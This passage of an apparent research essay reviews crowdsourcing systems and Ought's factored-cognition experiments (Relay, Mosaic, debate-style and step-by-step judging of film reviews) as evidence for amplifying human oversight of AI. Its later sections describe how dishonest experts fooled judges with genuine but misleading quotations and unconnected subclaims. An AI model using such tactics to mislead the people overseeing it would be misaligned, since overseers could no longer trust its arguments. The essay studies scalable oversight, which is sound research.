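The shared document also allows something like the pointers in Ought's plans. People who can exchange only short messages can't delegate an essay on architecture, because the finished essay would be too long to send back. Ought therefore lets them send pointers, which are references to longer texts that the recipient can open if necessary or just pass on to someone else. The watch user could likewise refer to "the introduction" and have a worker rewrite it without opening all of it on the watch.

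#### One level of delegation

WearWrite's workers could comment on each other's text and ask the watch user questions, but they could not split a task and hire other people for the parts. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues sketch several levels of subquestions for comparing two designs for a transit system. One question is which design would be more useful. To answer it, someone asks which groups of passengers each design would serve well or badly. For each group, someone else asks what matters most, such as cost or reliability, and how well each design does on it.

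A similar approach to "Related Work" might have had different people answer each of three questions in turn: what researchers in this field disagree about, which earlier systems bear on those disagreements, and how each system directs its workers. This might have kept the seizure study out of the draft, or produced a list of accurate answers that nobody knew how to turn into an argument. WearWrite gives no evidence either way because it never delegated beyond the first level. For the same reason, we also can't draw conclusions from it about the large trees in Ought's thought experiment, where workers act as overseers.

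If the watch user is treated as the overseer, having only one level of splitting is less of a problem, because the 2018 method also splits each question only once per round. That method reaches greater depth because the model learns from one round before the next begins. WearWrite could therefore serve as an example of one round, but it had no equivalent of the training step. The 2016 workers who left after a quarter of an hour took most of what they had learned with them, and their replacements had only the document to learn from.

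#### Who knew more?

The assistants in Ought's thought experiment know as much as the person they help. Nebeling and colleagues instead describe a crowd that helps watch users "translate their ideas into text". If we treat the workers as overseers, they had an expert, the watch user, to make up for their weakness. A group of people trying to oversee an AI system on a question that nobody can answer would have no such expert.

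The reversed gap in knowledge is an even bigger problem when the watch user is the overseer, but it doesn't apply to every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues expect the human's role to shift towards coordinating increasingly capable copies of the model as it improves. WearWrite resembles an early stage, when the workers are useful but the overseer still knows more. The main safety worry is about the later stages, when the overseer may not recognise a bad answer.

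The researchers could tell that the seizure study was irrelevant because they knew the field. Suppose the watch user had known less than the workers, and a worker had given a plausible reason for including the study. The screenshots and comments would have helped much less, because the user would have had little knowledge to check that reason against.

WearWrite also makes the overseer's part easier. Nebeling and colleagues point out that reading on a watch is easier than writing on one, so it makes sense for the crowd to write and the expert to respond. Amplification instead requires that splitting a question take less ability than answering it. A better keyboard would remove WearWrite's reason for delegating, but it wouldn't help an overseer who didn't understand the subject.

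### Saving time and exceeding ability

Suppose an expert needs 30 hours to write a paper alone at a desk. With a crowd, they spend 5 hours giving directions and 10 hours editing the draft, and the paper is as good as the one they would have written alone. The crowd has saved them 15 hours, but even a larger saving wouldn't show that the expert can now write papers that were previously beyond them.

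Nebeling and colleagues designed WearWrite to provide the first kind of benefit. They wanted the result to be similar to "what the expert could achieve on a desktop computer". They didn't set out to exceed that standard, so not exceeding it doesn't make WearWrite a failure, and its success isn't evidence that crowds can exceed an expert.

Ought treats these as separate questions too. It asks whether factored cognition can match one person working over a long period on essentially all important tasks and, if so, whether very large trees can go beyond other systematic ways of solving problems. WearWrite is loosely related to the first question, because it covers a single kind of task and its workers were not isolated from each other.

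The distinction is less sharp when the task is very long. If checking a design would take one person two hundred years, saving them time is the only way to make it possible. By the standard of Ought's fifteen-minute thought experiment, WearWrite may well have amplified its users, since few people could write a research paper on a watch without help.

But the limit WearWrite overcame was temporary. The researchers could finish the 2015 paper at a desktop, whereas an overseer who doesn't understand the work would still not understand it on a larger screen. The final edit is therefore the part of WearWrite least relevant to AI oversight, yet the quality of the published paper depended heavily on it.

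Under both readings, amplification also requires the team to do better than one of its members would alone. To test this, the researchers could have given a single freelancer the same outline and the same 36 hours, without the watch user or any colleagues. This person might have written a worse paper, or a more coherent one that used the same name for the watch user throughout. Until someone runs that comparison, WearWrite can't show that dividing the work among several people helped.

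### What WearWrite supports by itself

WearWrite supports the fairly narrow claim that an expert who knows roughly what a document should say can get a usable draft from non-experts by dictating an outline and answering their questions. If the watch user is the overseer, this is modest evidence that an early round of amplification could work on an open-ended task. If the workers are the overseers, it provides very little evidence for amplification, because they had the expert's plan, the whole document and, in 2015, hours to learn.

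WearWrite is still relevant to factored cognition. Ought notes that splitting up cognitive work is also of interest outside AI alignment, for instance in building tools that help people delegate work to each other. WearWrite is such a tool, and its successes and failures may be more useful for designing similar tools than for predicting how far amplification can go.

A small change would make WearWrite a better test of oversight. The researchers could give the watch to someone who doesn't know the subject and hire specialists to write the document. They could also ask some of the specialists to insert plausible errors, then count how many the watch user catches. This would keep the narrow interface and the open-ended task, but the workers would know more than the person directing them.

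## How much structure and context do crowd workers need?

Every worker in the WearWrite trials could open the whole document, so the trials don't show how much that access mattered. Several other crowd systems showed workers far less. Some of those systems, unlike WearWrite, were also compared with another way of doing the work.

Soylent (2010) adds a crowd of editors to Microsoft Word. In CrowdForge (2011), workers plan, research and write short articles. Turkomatic (2012) lets workers split a task themselves. In the Knowledge Accelerator (2016), workers assemble an article from web pages with nobody overseeing the whole article.

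| System | What a worker sees | Who sets the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent | One paragraph | The designers, in advance |
| CrowdForge | One heading, or the facts collected for it | The designers, though a worker writes the outline |
| Turkomatic | One part of the task | The workers, sometimes with the customer's help |
| Knowledge Accelerator | One web page, or short extracts | The designers, in advance |
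| WearWrite | The whole document | The watch user, through a task queue |

### Soylent: find, fix, verify

In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) estimated that about 30% of workers' responses to open-ended editing tasks are poor. When they asked workers to proofread an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, one corrected only the one misspelt word that a web browser would have underlined. Another worker, asked to reword a phrase, replaced "dominant" with a string of ten synonyms. A third changed the text to say that the book was a film.

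Their remedy was a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, it works as follows:

1. **Find.** Ten workers read the paragraph, and each marks at least one passage that could be shorter. Soylent keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** For each passage, three to five workers suggest a shorter version. They can read the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences that contain the passage.
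3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the suggestions, which appear in random order. Nobody who wrote a suggestion for the paragraph can vote.

Separating the first two stages stops workers from choosing the easiest problem and ignoring the rest. Asking several people for each fix protects against poor work. If 30% of suggestions are bad, and workers make mistakes independently, the chance that three suggestions are all bad is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%. With five suggestions it is about 0.2%.

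In tests, the procedure cut five texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Shortening one 272-word blog post took 158 workers, who were paid $4.57 in total. In a separate proofreading test, the crowd found 33 of 49 errors, while Word's grammar checker found 15. Soylent then fixed 29 of the 33.

Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are better at checking edits than at writing them. The proofreading results support this, since voters usually picked a good correction even though 28 of the 62 suggestions were ungrammatical. The shortening results are less encouraging. Of the 126 suggested cuts, 37 (29%) were ungrammatical. Voters accepted 18 of these and rejected 15 good cuts, so they were wrong about 26% of the cuts, which is hardly better than the writers' 29% error rate. About 20% of the cuts that survived the vote were still bad.

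The difference probably comes from the voters' tasks. Voters can choose the best correction even if they overlook several bad ones, but Soylent kept every shortened version they failed to reject.

Some mistakes came from missing context, which voting can't supply. In one text, the workers didn't know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they couldn't tell that the author meant "GUIs". In another, one worker cut a remark in brackets and a second worker cut the main phrase it belonged to. Either cut would have been reasonable on its own. Kittur (2015), who introduced a reprint of the paper, considers this an important limitation and notes that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several separate passages that depend on each other.

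Soylent also lets users write their own instructions, much as a WearWrite user dictates a task. Ten students and office staff, and one of the researchers, tried this on jobs such as changing a story to the present tense. On average, 88% of workers understood the request and made an honest effort, but only 71% returned flawless work. Some workers completed only part of a two-part request, such as finding a picture but not the requested proof that its licence allowed reuse. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) notes that small changes to instructions can alter what workers do.

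### CrowdForge: partition, map, reduce

Unlike Soylent, which starts with a finished text, CrowdForge starts with only a topic. Its designers borrowed a method programmers use to spread a computation over many machines. For an encyclopedia article, one worker writes an outline in a "partition" task. In "map" tasks, several workers each find one fact for a heading and provide a link to the source. In a "reduce" task, another worker turns the facts for that heading into a paragraph. The software then joins the paragraphs in order.

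The researchers produced five articles about New York City this way. Each took about 36 tasks and cost $3.26 on average. They also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen workers rated each article out of five for its facts, language and structure, and for how much they liked it.

The group articles were rated 4.01 on average, the individual ones 3.75, and an entry on the city from the Simple English Wikipedia 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality. Dividing the work had an advantage, but it was modest and based on only 13 crowd-written articles. The group articles were also about two-thirds longer, and raters may have scored them higher for the extra facts. A person offered three dollars for an article has little reason to keep researching, whereas CrowdForge pays someone for each fact. The higher ratings may therefore be due as much to how workers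 were paid as to dividing the thinking into small pieces.

The first step was a weak point, because the faults in one worker's outline carried through to the finished article. On another topic, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the researchers therefore had twenty workers each write an outline, and then had others combine the best parts of three outlines without adding anything new. Raters preferred a combined outline to an original one 61% of the time. People who had never planned an article could apparently improve a plan when they had several to compare.

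A harder test was to turn a *Science* paper into a news story. The paper was about how knowing what others like affects which songs become popular. Two professional journalists helped design the steps, so the workers didn't plan this task themselves. The researchers first gave workers the full paper and asked for the most important finding, but this was too much for them. Workers did better with only the abstract and an example from another story. Less context helped in this case because the abstract was already limited to the main points.

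The workers' opening paragraphs scored from 1.25 to 6.25 out of seven. The four raters were a journalist, one of the *Science* paper's authors, a graduate student and one of the CrowdForge researchers. Seven of the first ten workers included the main news in their opening. But none of the openings or descriptions mentioned the paper's other important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would succeed. That author said many professional reporters had missed it too.

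### Turkomatic: workers who plan

CrowdForge's workers could choose an article's headings, but unlike Turkomatic's workers, they couldn't decide that it needed an extra round of research. In Turkomatic, a worker who receives a task first decides whether it is small enough to do for the price offered. If it is, someone does it. If not, a worker splits it into parts, and each part goes back to the crowd, where other workers face the same choice. This process is closer to Ought's tree of questions than anything in WearWrite is.

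The results were mixed. *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of student notes on the research from 1Cademy, reports that workers had trouble planning on their own. Some plans went badly wrong early on. Later workers noticed that something was wrong and tried to repair the work, and a few emailed the researchers with suggestions for improving the task.

The researchers then reran the essay-writing, blog and question-answering tasks, once with workers recruited for their greater expertise at the University of California, Berkeley, and once with the ordinary crowd but with the customer able to watch and edit the plan as it developed. Both changes helped, though the experiments were informal.

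Recruiting better workers adds ability, while a customer who steps in mostly adds knowledge of what the work is for. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* explains why that knowledge helps by comparing the crowd with a designer and client, who normally settle on a solution together. Turkomatic's workers, by contrast, had to plan with little idea of what the customer wanted.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to direct AI workers, since even occasional corrections to a plan seem to help. It is less encouraging for factored cognition, because the customer who corrected the plans could see all of them and knew what a good result would look like, while a person in the middle of Ought's tree has neither advantage.

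### The Knowledge Accelerator: an article without an editor

Most crowd systems that produce complex work leave a few people in charge of the big picture. Hahn, Chang, Kim and Kittur built the Knowledge Accelerator to see whether software could take over that job. Chen (2020), in *The Knowledge Accelerator*, describes their aim as breaking big-picture thinking into small pieces. Each worker sees part of the material and makes a small contribution, and the system combines these contributions into an article.

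The system produces articles that answer everyday questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, an example given by Carnegie Mellon University (2016). Feldman and McInnis describe the early steps:

1. Five workers each search the web and return the five best results. That gives at most 25 pages, and fewer if they agree. A page that two or more workers return is probably relevant.
2. Two workers review each page and copy out five short extracts.
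3. If a page keeps yielding useful extracts, the system hires more workers to read it, because nobody can know in advance how much a page contains.

Other workers then group the extracts by topic and turn them into an article.

Small tasks of this kind can easily produce an unbalanced result. In trials, many workers took all their extracts from the top of the page, so the designers highlighted the parts that others had already used, which encouraged workers to look further down. The workers still didn't see the whole project, but they saw enough of each other's choices to avoid repeating them. CrowdForge's fact-finders couldn't see what others had chosen, so several of them could submit the same fact.

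Extracts also lose meaning outside their original page. One designer had come across enough of these extracts to describe them as torture, and told Feldman and McInnis about a sentence saying that the Connecticut Huskies had won the championship "this December". Readers of the original page could tell which team and year it meant, but a worker with only the sentence had to know about the university's sports teams or look them up.

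Despite such problems, raters generally preferred the crowd's finished articles to leading web pages on the same questions. The articles also matched or came close to some carefully edited reference sources. This is some of the best evidence that people who each see only part of a document can produce a coherent whole. WearWrite's workers could check any sentence against the rest of the text, whereas these workers relied mostly on the procedure to fit the pieces together.

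The comparison favors the crowd in one respect, because an article that draws on many web pages ought to cover a question better than any one of them does. One person with the same budget could also have read the 25 pages and written a summary, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the crowd's article was better than that summary would have been.

The questions also had existing answers. To write about a blocked drain, workers have to find advice, keep what's good and put it in order, but they don't have to work out how drains behave. Ought wants groups of people to reach answers that nobody has written down, so they can't look up an insight they're missing.

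The Knowledge Accelerator's designers had also fixed the steps in advance, so it tests only whether people can contribute to a whole they can't see. Factored cognition also depends on whether people can divide a problem themselves, which Turkomatic tests. Its workers did much worse without help.

Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition* (2016) reports that Kittur hopes eventually to capture some of what each person learns online so that later people can learn faster. If that worked, it would help with the gradual learning that Ought finds hard to replace. The Knowledge Accelerator passes on extracts and articles, but not a worker's skill at judging plumbing advice.

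### What small tasks do to the people doing them

Cheng and colleagues studied microtasks without building a large system around them. People did arithmetic, sorting and transcription, each either as a single task or in small steps. The small steps took longer overall, but people made fewer mistakes, found the work easier and recovered better from interruptions. All three jobs have obvious steps, so the experiment measures the benefits of splitting work that is easy to split.

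The order of tasks matters too. In *Chain Reactions* (2016), Cai, Iqbal and Teevan gave people series of short writing tasks. People did simple tasks faster after another task of the same type. They found difficult tasks less tiring when the previous task had the same content, presumably because they already had some context. The order didn't affect the quality of the difficult tasks, though, so it seems to affect comfort and speed more than ability.

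In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) asked workers to review six products they owned. Some received an expert's comments after each review, some assessed their own work, and the rest got no feedback. Both expert feedback and self-assessment led to better reviews than no feedback. Workers who heard from an expert also revised more, but self-assessment alone produced much of the benefit. For an overseer with little time, a good list of questions for workers to ask themselves may be nearly as useful as a personal reply.

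All of these workers were strangers to the projects, whereas the people who used MicroWriter already knew the subject and each other. Teevan and colleagues gave the tool to 19 Microsoft employees in six groups, who used it to write reports about their own projects. They entered ideas one at a time, labeled them, merged similar labels and wrote a paragraph from each small set of ideas. The designers meant each task to make sense on its own.

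In practice, people kept talking to each other, asking what a colleague's idea meant before labelling it. When merging the labels, they sometimes couldn't remember what they had meant by their own. Ten of the 14 people who answered a survey disliked this stage, while 12 had enjoyed entering ideas. Some found it stressful that they couldn't see the big picture.

The reports averaged 724 words. Seven of the 14 participants agreed that theirs was a useful starting point and nobody disagreed, which is similar to what the WearWrite researchers thought of their own first draft. The study didn't compare these reports with ones written the ordinary way, so we can't tell whether the small tasks improved them. But background knowledge clearly wasn't enough, because these people knew more about their subject than any hired crowd would and still needed to know why they were being shown a particular phrase.

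### When the goal changes

Soylent, CrowdForge and the Knowledge Accelerator all rely on somebody knowing in advance which steps will lead to a good result. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that this can't work for truly complex projects, because people discover what they need to do while doing it. They followed six teams, with 22 workers in all, developing websites according to a fixed series of steps.

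The steps helped people coordinate, but they also prevented some workers from switching to a better approach they had found, as 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) explains. Since workers could each finish their own step alone, they tended to think about that step and not about the website. Bernstein (2017) argues more generally that this way of working confines crowds to "goals so predictable that they can be entirely pre-defined".

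This seems right about most of the systems described so far. CrowdForge's news story needed 31 kinds of task, and the researchers had to try several versions of some of them before workers could do them. The designers did much of the hard thinking when they designed the steps, and they could see the whole problem. Someone who counts only the workers' contributions will overestimate what they achieved without an expert.

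The objection applies less directly to factored cognition, because people can ask a second question that depends on the answer to the first, so the plan can change as they go. But they can't change the question they were given. If someone three levels down realises that the whole approach is mistaken, they can say so in their answer, whereas Turkomatic's workers had to email the researchers. The people above them must then understand the problem and pass it on.

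Bernstein's alternative is to organise crowds like companies instead of like algorithms. The first version was flash teams (2014), which hire experts online for a project and manage the handoffs between them. They produced design prototypes, online courses and short animations in about half the working time of teams that managed themselves. Flash organizations (2017) also give people roles and managers, and let them change the structure as the project develops. These organizations have designed a product, developed software and produced a game.

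These results are impressive, but they don't show whether weak workers can do complex work, because the workers are experts who can talk to each other and see much more of the project than a single task. If complex work requires all of this, weak workers with a partial view can't do it, which is roughly what Retelny and colleagues argue.

There are less drastic ways to let a plan change. Ensemble (2014) gives a writing project a leader who directs the crowd, much as WearWrite does. *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2016) did without a leader. Its workers, hired on Mechanical Turk, wrote short stories by repeatedly reading the draft, choosing a broad goal for improving it, and dividing that goal into specific edits. The stories were better than those from a process in which workers simply kept improving the text. So ordinary workers can change direction in the middle of a project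 if someone gives them the whole draft and a reason to think about it. But a short story fits on a screen, and it isn't clear what would replace the whole draft in a project too large for anyone to read.

### Testing context against structure

The systems above differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which feature mattered. Luther, Hahn and colleagues (2015) ran a more direct test in *Crowdlines*. They gave 153 workers 25-topic lists from two introductory psychology courses and asked them to group the topics that belonged together. They randomly assigned each worker one of four versions of the task.

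In the version with the least context, workers saw one topic from each list, said whether the two were related, and moved on to the next of the 25 × 25 = 625 possible pairs. In the version with the most context and least structure, they saw both lists and could work in any order.

The researchers compared each worker's groups with those of two psychologists and scored the match from 0 to 1. The score falls when a worker includes topics the expert left out or leaves out topics the expert included. If the expert matches a topic with two others, and the worker matches it with one of those and one wrong topic, the score is 0.5.

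| What workers saw | Order of work | Finished the task | Average time | Match with the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | Free | 63.4% | 19.8 minutes | 0.46 and 0.48 |
| Both lists | One topic at a time | 50.0% | 21.6 minutes | 0.41 and 0.44 |
| One topic and the whole second list | One topic at a time | 25.7% | 21.8 minutes | 0.38 and 0.39 |
| One pair of topics | Fixed | 16.3% | 26.6 minutes | 0.39 and 0.39 |

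Workers did best when they could see everything and choose their own order, although the researchers had expected the third version to give the best results. The first two rows differ only in structure, and the freer version scored higher. The second and third differ only in context, and the version with both lists scored higher. Each difference was statistically reliable when measured against one of the two experts but not the other.

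The differences in quality are fairly small, and none of the groups matched the experts closely. More strikingly, five out of six people gave up on comparing pairs, the most "factored" version of the task and the one that resembles ranking photographs two at a time. Those who persisted were probably unusually patient, so the low score may still overstate how well that version works. AI workers wouldn't get bored in the same way, but they could still miss connections visible only in the full list.

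Fifty topics fit on a screen, and Luther and colleagues suggest dividing longer material. Their second experiment shows that how it is recombined matters a great deal. Seven workers merged eight course outlines, two at a time, in one of two ways. In the first, each worker added one new outline to the result so far. In the second, workers merged the outlines in pairs, then merged the results in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

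The tournament and the one-by-one method used the same number of people and the same basic task, but the tournament took 88 minutes instead of 182 and preserved more of the material. About 70% of topics survived each round of the tournament, compared with 55% when workers added outlines one by one. A topic in the tournament has to survive three rounds, so its chance of reaching the final outline is about 34% (0.7<sup>3</sup>). A topic from the first outline in the other method has to survive seven, which gives it a chance of under 2% (0.55<sup>7</sup>). This calculation is rough because the rates are averages, but it shows how a long chain of reasonable edits can remove almost everything the first people contributed.

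The merging method also affected people who later used the outlines. The researchers asked 115 people to plan a short psychology course and compared their topics with a standard list. People with a tournament outline scored 0.41, those with only a search engine scored 0.32, and those with an outline from the one-by-one method scored 0.28. A poorly merged outline may therefore have been worse than no outline, although the difference between 0.28 and 0.32 could be due to chance.

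Workers find purpose the hardest kind of context to guess. Another designer told Feldman and McInnis about asking a crowd to expand some notes and a sentence opposing oil drilling in Alaska. The crowd returned text strongly in favour of drilling. Seeing more of the document might have helped the workers, but so would one more sentence explaining the author's view.

However, extra guidance doesn't always help. Salehi and colleagues tested five of their methods for briefing crowd writers on 66 mediocre paragraphs, according to 1Cademy's *Study 1 (Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks)*. The briefings helped most with weak and average text. Limited communication could make an already good paragraph worse, perhaps because workers felt they had to change something.

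The most valuable context an overseer with little time can give is therefore whatever workers can't figure out for themselves, especially the purpose of the work and the meaning of anything taken from elsewhere. Structure does the most harm when it forces workers to finish a step after they have realized it is the wrong one.

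## Can people who see only a fragment solve or judge the whole?

The Knowledge Accelerator's workers could build an article from fragments partly because its designers had planned every step for them. In Ought's experiments, volunteers had no such plan and had to work out for themselves how to solve a problem, with a few minutes or a few hundred characters each. They solved few of the problems and were only moderately good at judging whether someone else's argument was sound. But the experiments were small, and people still disagree about what they imply for AI.

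### Relay: ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, suggested a game called Relay, in which a team solves a programming puzzle by email and nobody may work on it for more than ten minutes. The first player might think of three approaches and ask later players to look into one each. Nobody would have to follow the solution from beginning to end.

Ben Goldhaber built a web app for the game and ran it from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of math problems that usually need both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle along with a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over, and the chain continued until someone found an answer the website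 accepted.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four.

Most of the problems got very little work, so this result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes for each of the 40 problems, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Ought counted only 25 problems with at least five attempts, so the other 15 got at most four attempts, or 40 minutes. A single programmer given the same time would probably have left some problems unfinished too, even without having to read anyone else's notes.

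Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, draw no firm comparison with solo work because they had no group solving the same puzzles alone and can't say how long the relay would have taken on the problems it never solved. The players' skill also varied a lot. Ought points out that some could not have solved these puzzles even by themselves, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to splitting the work. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

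The count of four also excludes some near misses. On a problem called "A Scoop of Blancmange", 13 attempts produced an answer off by 0.00000001. Seven people made good progress on another problem without finishing it. On "Prize Strings", by contrast, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours between them on "Pandigital Step Numbers". The puzzle involves numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9, so the program had to track which digits it had already used. One line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Someone with a whole afternoon might have found it, but each player had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, read a long program written by strangers and work out why its answer was wrong.

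More players would not necessarily have helped, because each new one started with the same handicap. A test might have helped. For example, a player could have run the program on a case small enough to count by hand and left the correct result for the others to compare with. Ought lists writing tests for parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed useful.

### What a good handover looked like

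One Relay player remembers opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but not what to do next. Reading them could take the full ten minutes. This player made the most progress when there was a definite next step. On one problem, an earlier player had worked out that the group needed a fast way to tell whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

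The prime-number test is a self-contained subproblem in Ought's sense, but somebody had to understand the larger puzzle well enough to see that the test was needed. Finding a bug is much harder to delegate this way because it usually requires understanding both the puzzle and the program.

To keep the notes readable, players also began using square brackets and crossed-out text to show later players what they could skip, much as WearWrite's workers crossed out finished points in the outline. Some spent their whole turn tidying the document. According to Ought, players usually needed several attempts to learn that the group did better when they made a small contribution and left things clearer for the next player than when they tried to get as far as they could. Since most of the 103 volunteers worked on only a few problems, many probably stopped before they learned this.

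### Mosaic: a tree of questions

Players in Relay could read everything earlier players had left. In Mosaic, Ought's app for trees of questions, a participant saw only one question and the answers to their own subquestions.

Ought (2018) planned for a human manager to decide which app user should work on which question, but this was harder than expected, so the developers automated it. Late in 2018 they ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

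A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours in Mosaic. The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried, mainly because they ran out of time. Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and expected that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that these sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

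In most sessions people had about 90 seconds for each question in the tree. This made them frantic, and Ought came to think it would be better to limit how much they could read and write, for instance to 400 characters each. This seems right, because people who fail under a tight time limit may just have been rushed. If they have plenty of time but only 400 characters, they are more likely to have failed for lack of context.

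To save time, the developers also introduced "oracles", people who could see all the background material and had no time limit. They answered the subquestions that a tree could obviously handle, so the others could concentrate on the doubtful ones. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but when a tree reaches the right answer with an oracle's help, we can't conclude that people with fragments could have reached it without one.

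### From solving to judging

In March 2019 the researchers switched from asking people to solve problems in pieces to factored evaluation, in which different people each check one step of an argument. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as in Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability with a tree of questions. A method for telling better answers from worse ones also gives developers something to train an AI system on, even if the system can't copy human reasoning exactly.

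At first, the researchers set this up as a contest about album reviews. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, much less than the full review. Two experts who had read the full review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, proposed different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts again gave competing answers to each. A new judge then had to choose between those answers, and could ask more questions if necessary. The experts could argue however they liked but couldn't invent quotations.

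These trees grow quickly. If every judge asks six questions, the next three levels contain 6, 36 and 216 contests. One tree still had no verdict after more than two months, though 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. To keep trees manageable, the researchers later had the experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest.

Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played. But many of the strategies that emerged were too closely tied to album reviews or to the rules of the game, and Ought decided that its own staff would have to develop better ones. By October 2019, it had not shown that the method worked reliably.

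### One step of an argument at a time

The film-review study of January 2020 was simpler. Experts wrote out the arguments in advance, so judges had nothing to ask and no plan to make. Ought describes the procedure as follows:

1. An expert reads a Roger Ebert film review and writes a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert must be at least 90% sure that the claim is true, or at least 90% sure that it is false.
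2. The expert builds the best case for the claim out of several subclaims, each with short quotations from the review.
3. Another expert who has read the review adds quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Each judge sees one step. Some see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it is to be true. Others see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim is if all the subclaims are true.
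5. At least four people judge each step. The researchers combine their estimates into one figure for the step.

They then apply a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if the figure for every step is above a set threshold, so one weak step is enough to reject the claim.

One argument in the study was about a review of a film banned in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The four supporting subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. This gives five steps to judge, the four subclaims and the inference from them to the main claim.

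Suppose the combined figures are 80%, 75%, 85% and 70% for the subclaims and 65% for the last step, and the threshold is 50%. Every step passes, so the method accepts the claim. If the last figure were 40%, the method would reject it. (These figures are invented to show the rule.)

The claim was false. The reviewer was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, and the politics had nothing to do with it. The subclaims mention the politics and the excitement, but none connects the two. The judges overlooked this gap. The expert arguing against the claim couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, which didn't comment on the argument.

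The weakest-link rule makes it hard for a bad argument to pass, but it also rejects many sound ones. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument with five steps has a 59% chance of passing (0.9<sup>5</sup>). Ought hopes to use trees with five levels, which should be able to settle more claims than the two-level trees in this study. With four supporting points at every level, a five-level tree has 341 steps. Even if judges passed each sound step 99% of the time, only about 3% of sound arguments would pass. Larger trees therefore need much more reliable judges or a less strict rule.

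### How well did the judges do?

The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The researchers tested each in three versions (the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the full argument with subclaims) and collected 2,722 judgments in all.

They combined the judgments on a step by taking a percentile. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, while a low percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful judges. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. In the results, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

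| What judges saw | Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 72nd, 59% (fitted) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim with quotations | 30th, 69% (fitted) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Full argument | 1st, 23% (fitted) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Full argument | 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Full argument | 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full argument | 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

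In the best result for the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and missed the other 14 true claims. It judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, while rejecting every claim without reading anything would have been correct for 25.

"Fitted" means that the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. These figures are therefore about the best the method could do on these arguments. With the middle estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy drops to 0.55, barely better than chance. Ought reports that high accuracy depended on a narrow range of settings.

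The best setting, the 1st percentile of the estimates, is strange because it nearly gives every judge a veto. With only a handful of estimates, the 1st percentile is very close to the lowest one. The average full argument received about 32 judgments, and roughly one estimate below 23% was enough to reject it. This worked because judges tended to be too trusting. On most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. But the result also depends on how many people judge each step, since a larger group is more likely to include someone very doubtful, and the researchers didn't keep that number constant.

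The arguments helped. People who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so they couldn't tell from the wording which ones were true. The study doesn't show that dividing an argument into several steps helped. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 true claims and one false one. With only the claim and a few quotations, which a single judge can read at once, it accepted nine true claims and two false ones. Judges of the full arguments could also see slightly more text in some steps.

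The test favoured the method in other ways. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study and were told to pick claims that suited arguments of this size. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, although the researchers tried to avoid this and excluded those who said it had affected them.

### When an accurate quotation misleads

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. To support it, the expert quoted the reviewer's remarks that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Both quotations are genuine, and a judge who sees only them could reasonably think the activists are teenagers. But the reviewer was calling adults immature, as other parts of the review make clear. One mentions that an activist is a college graduate.

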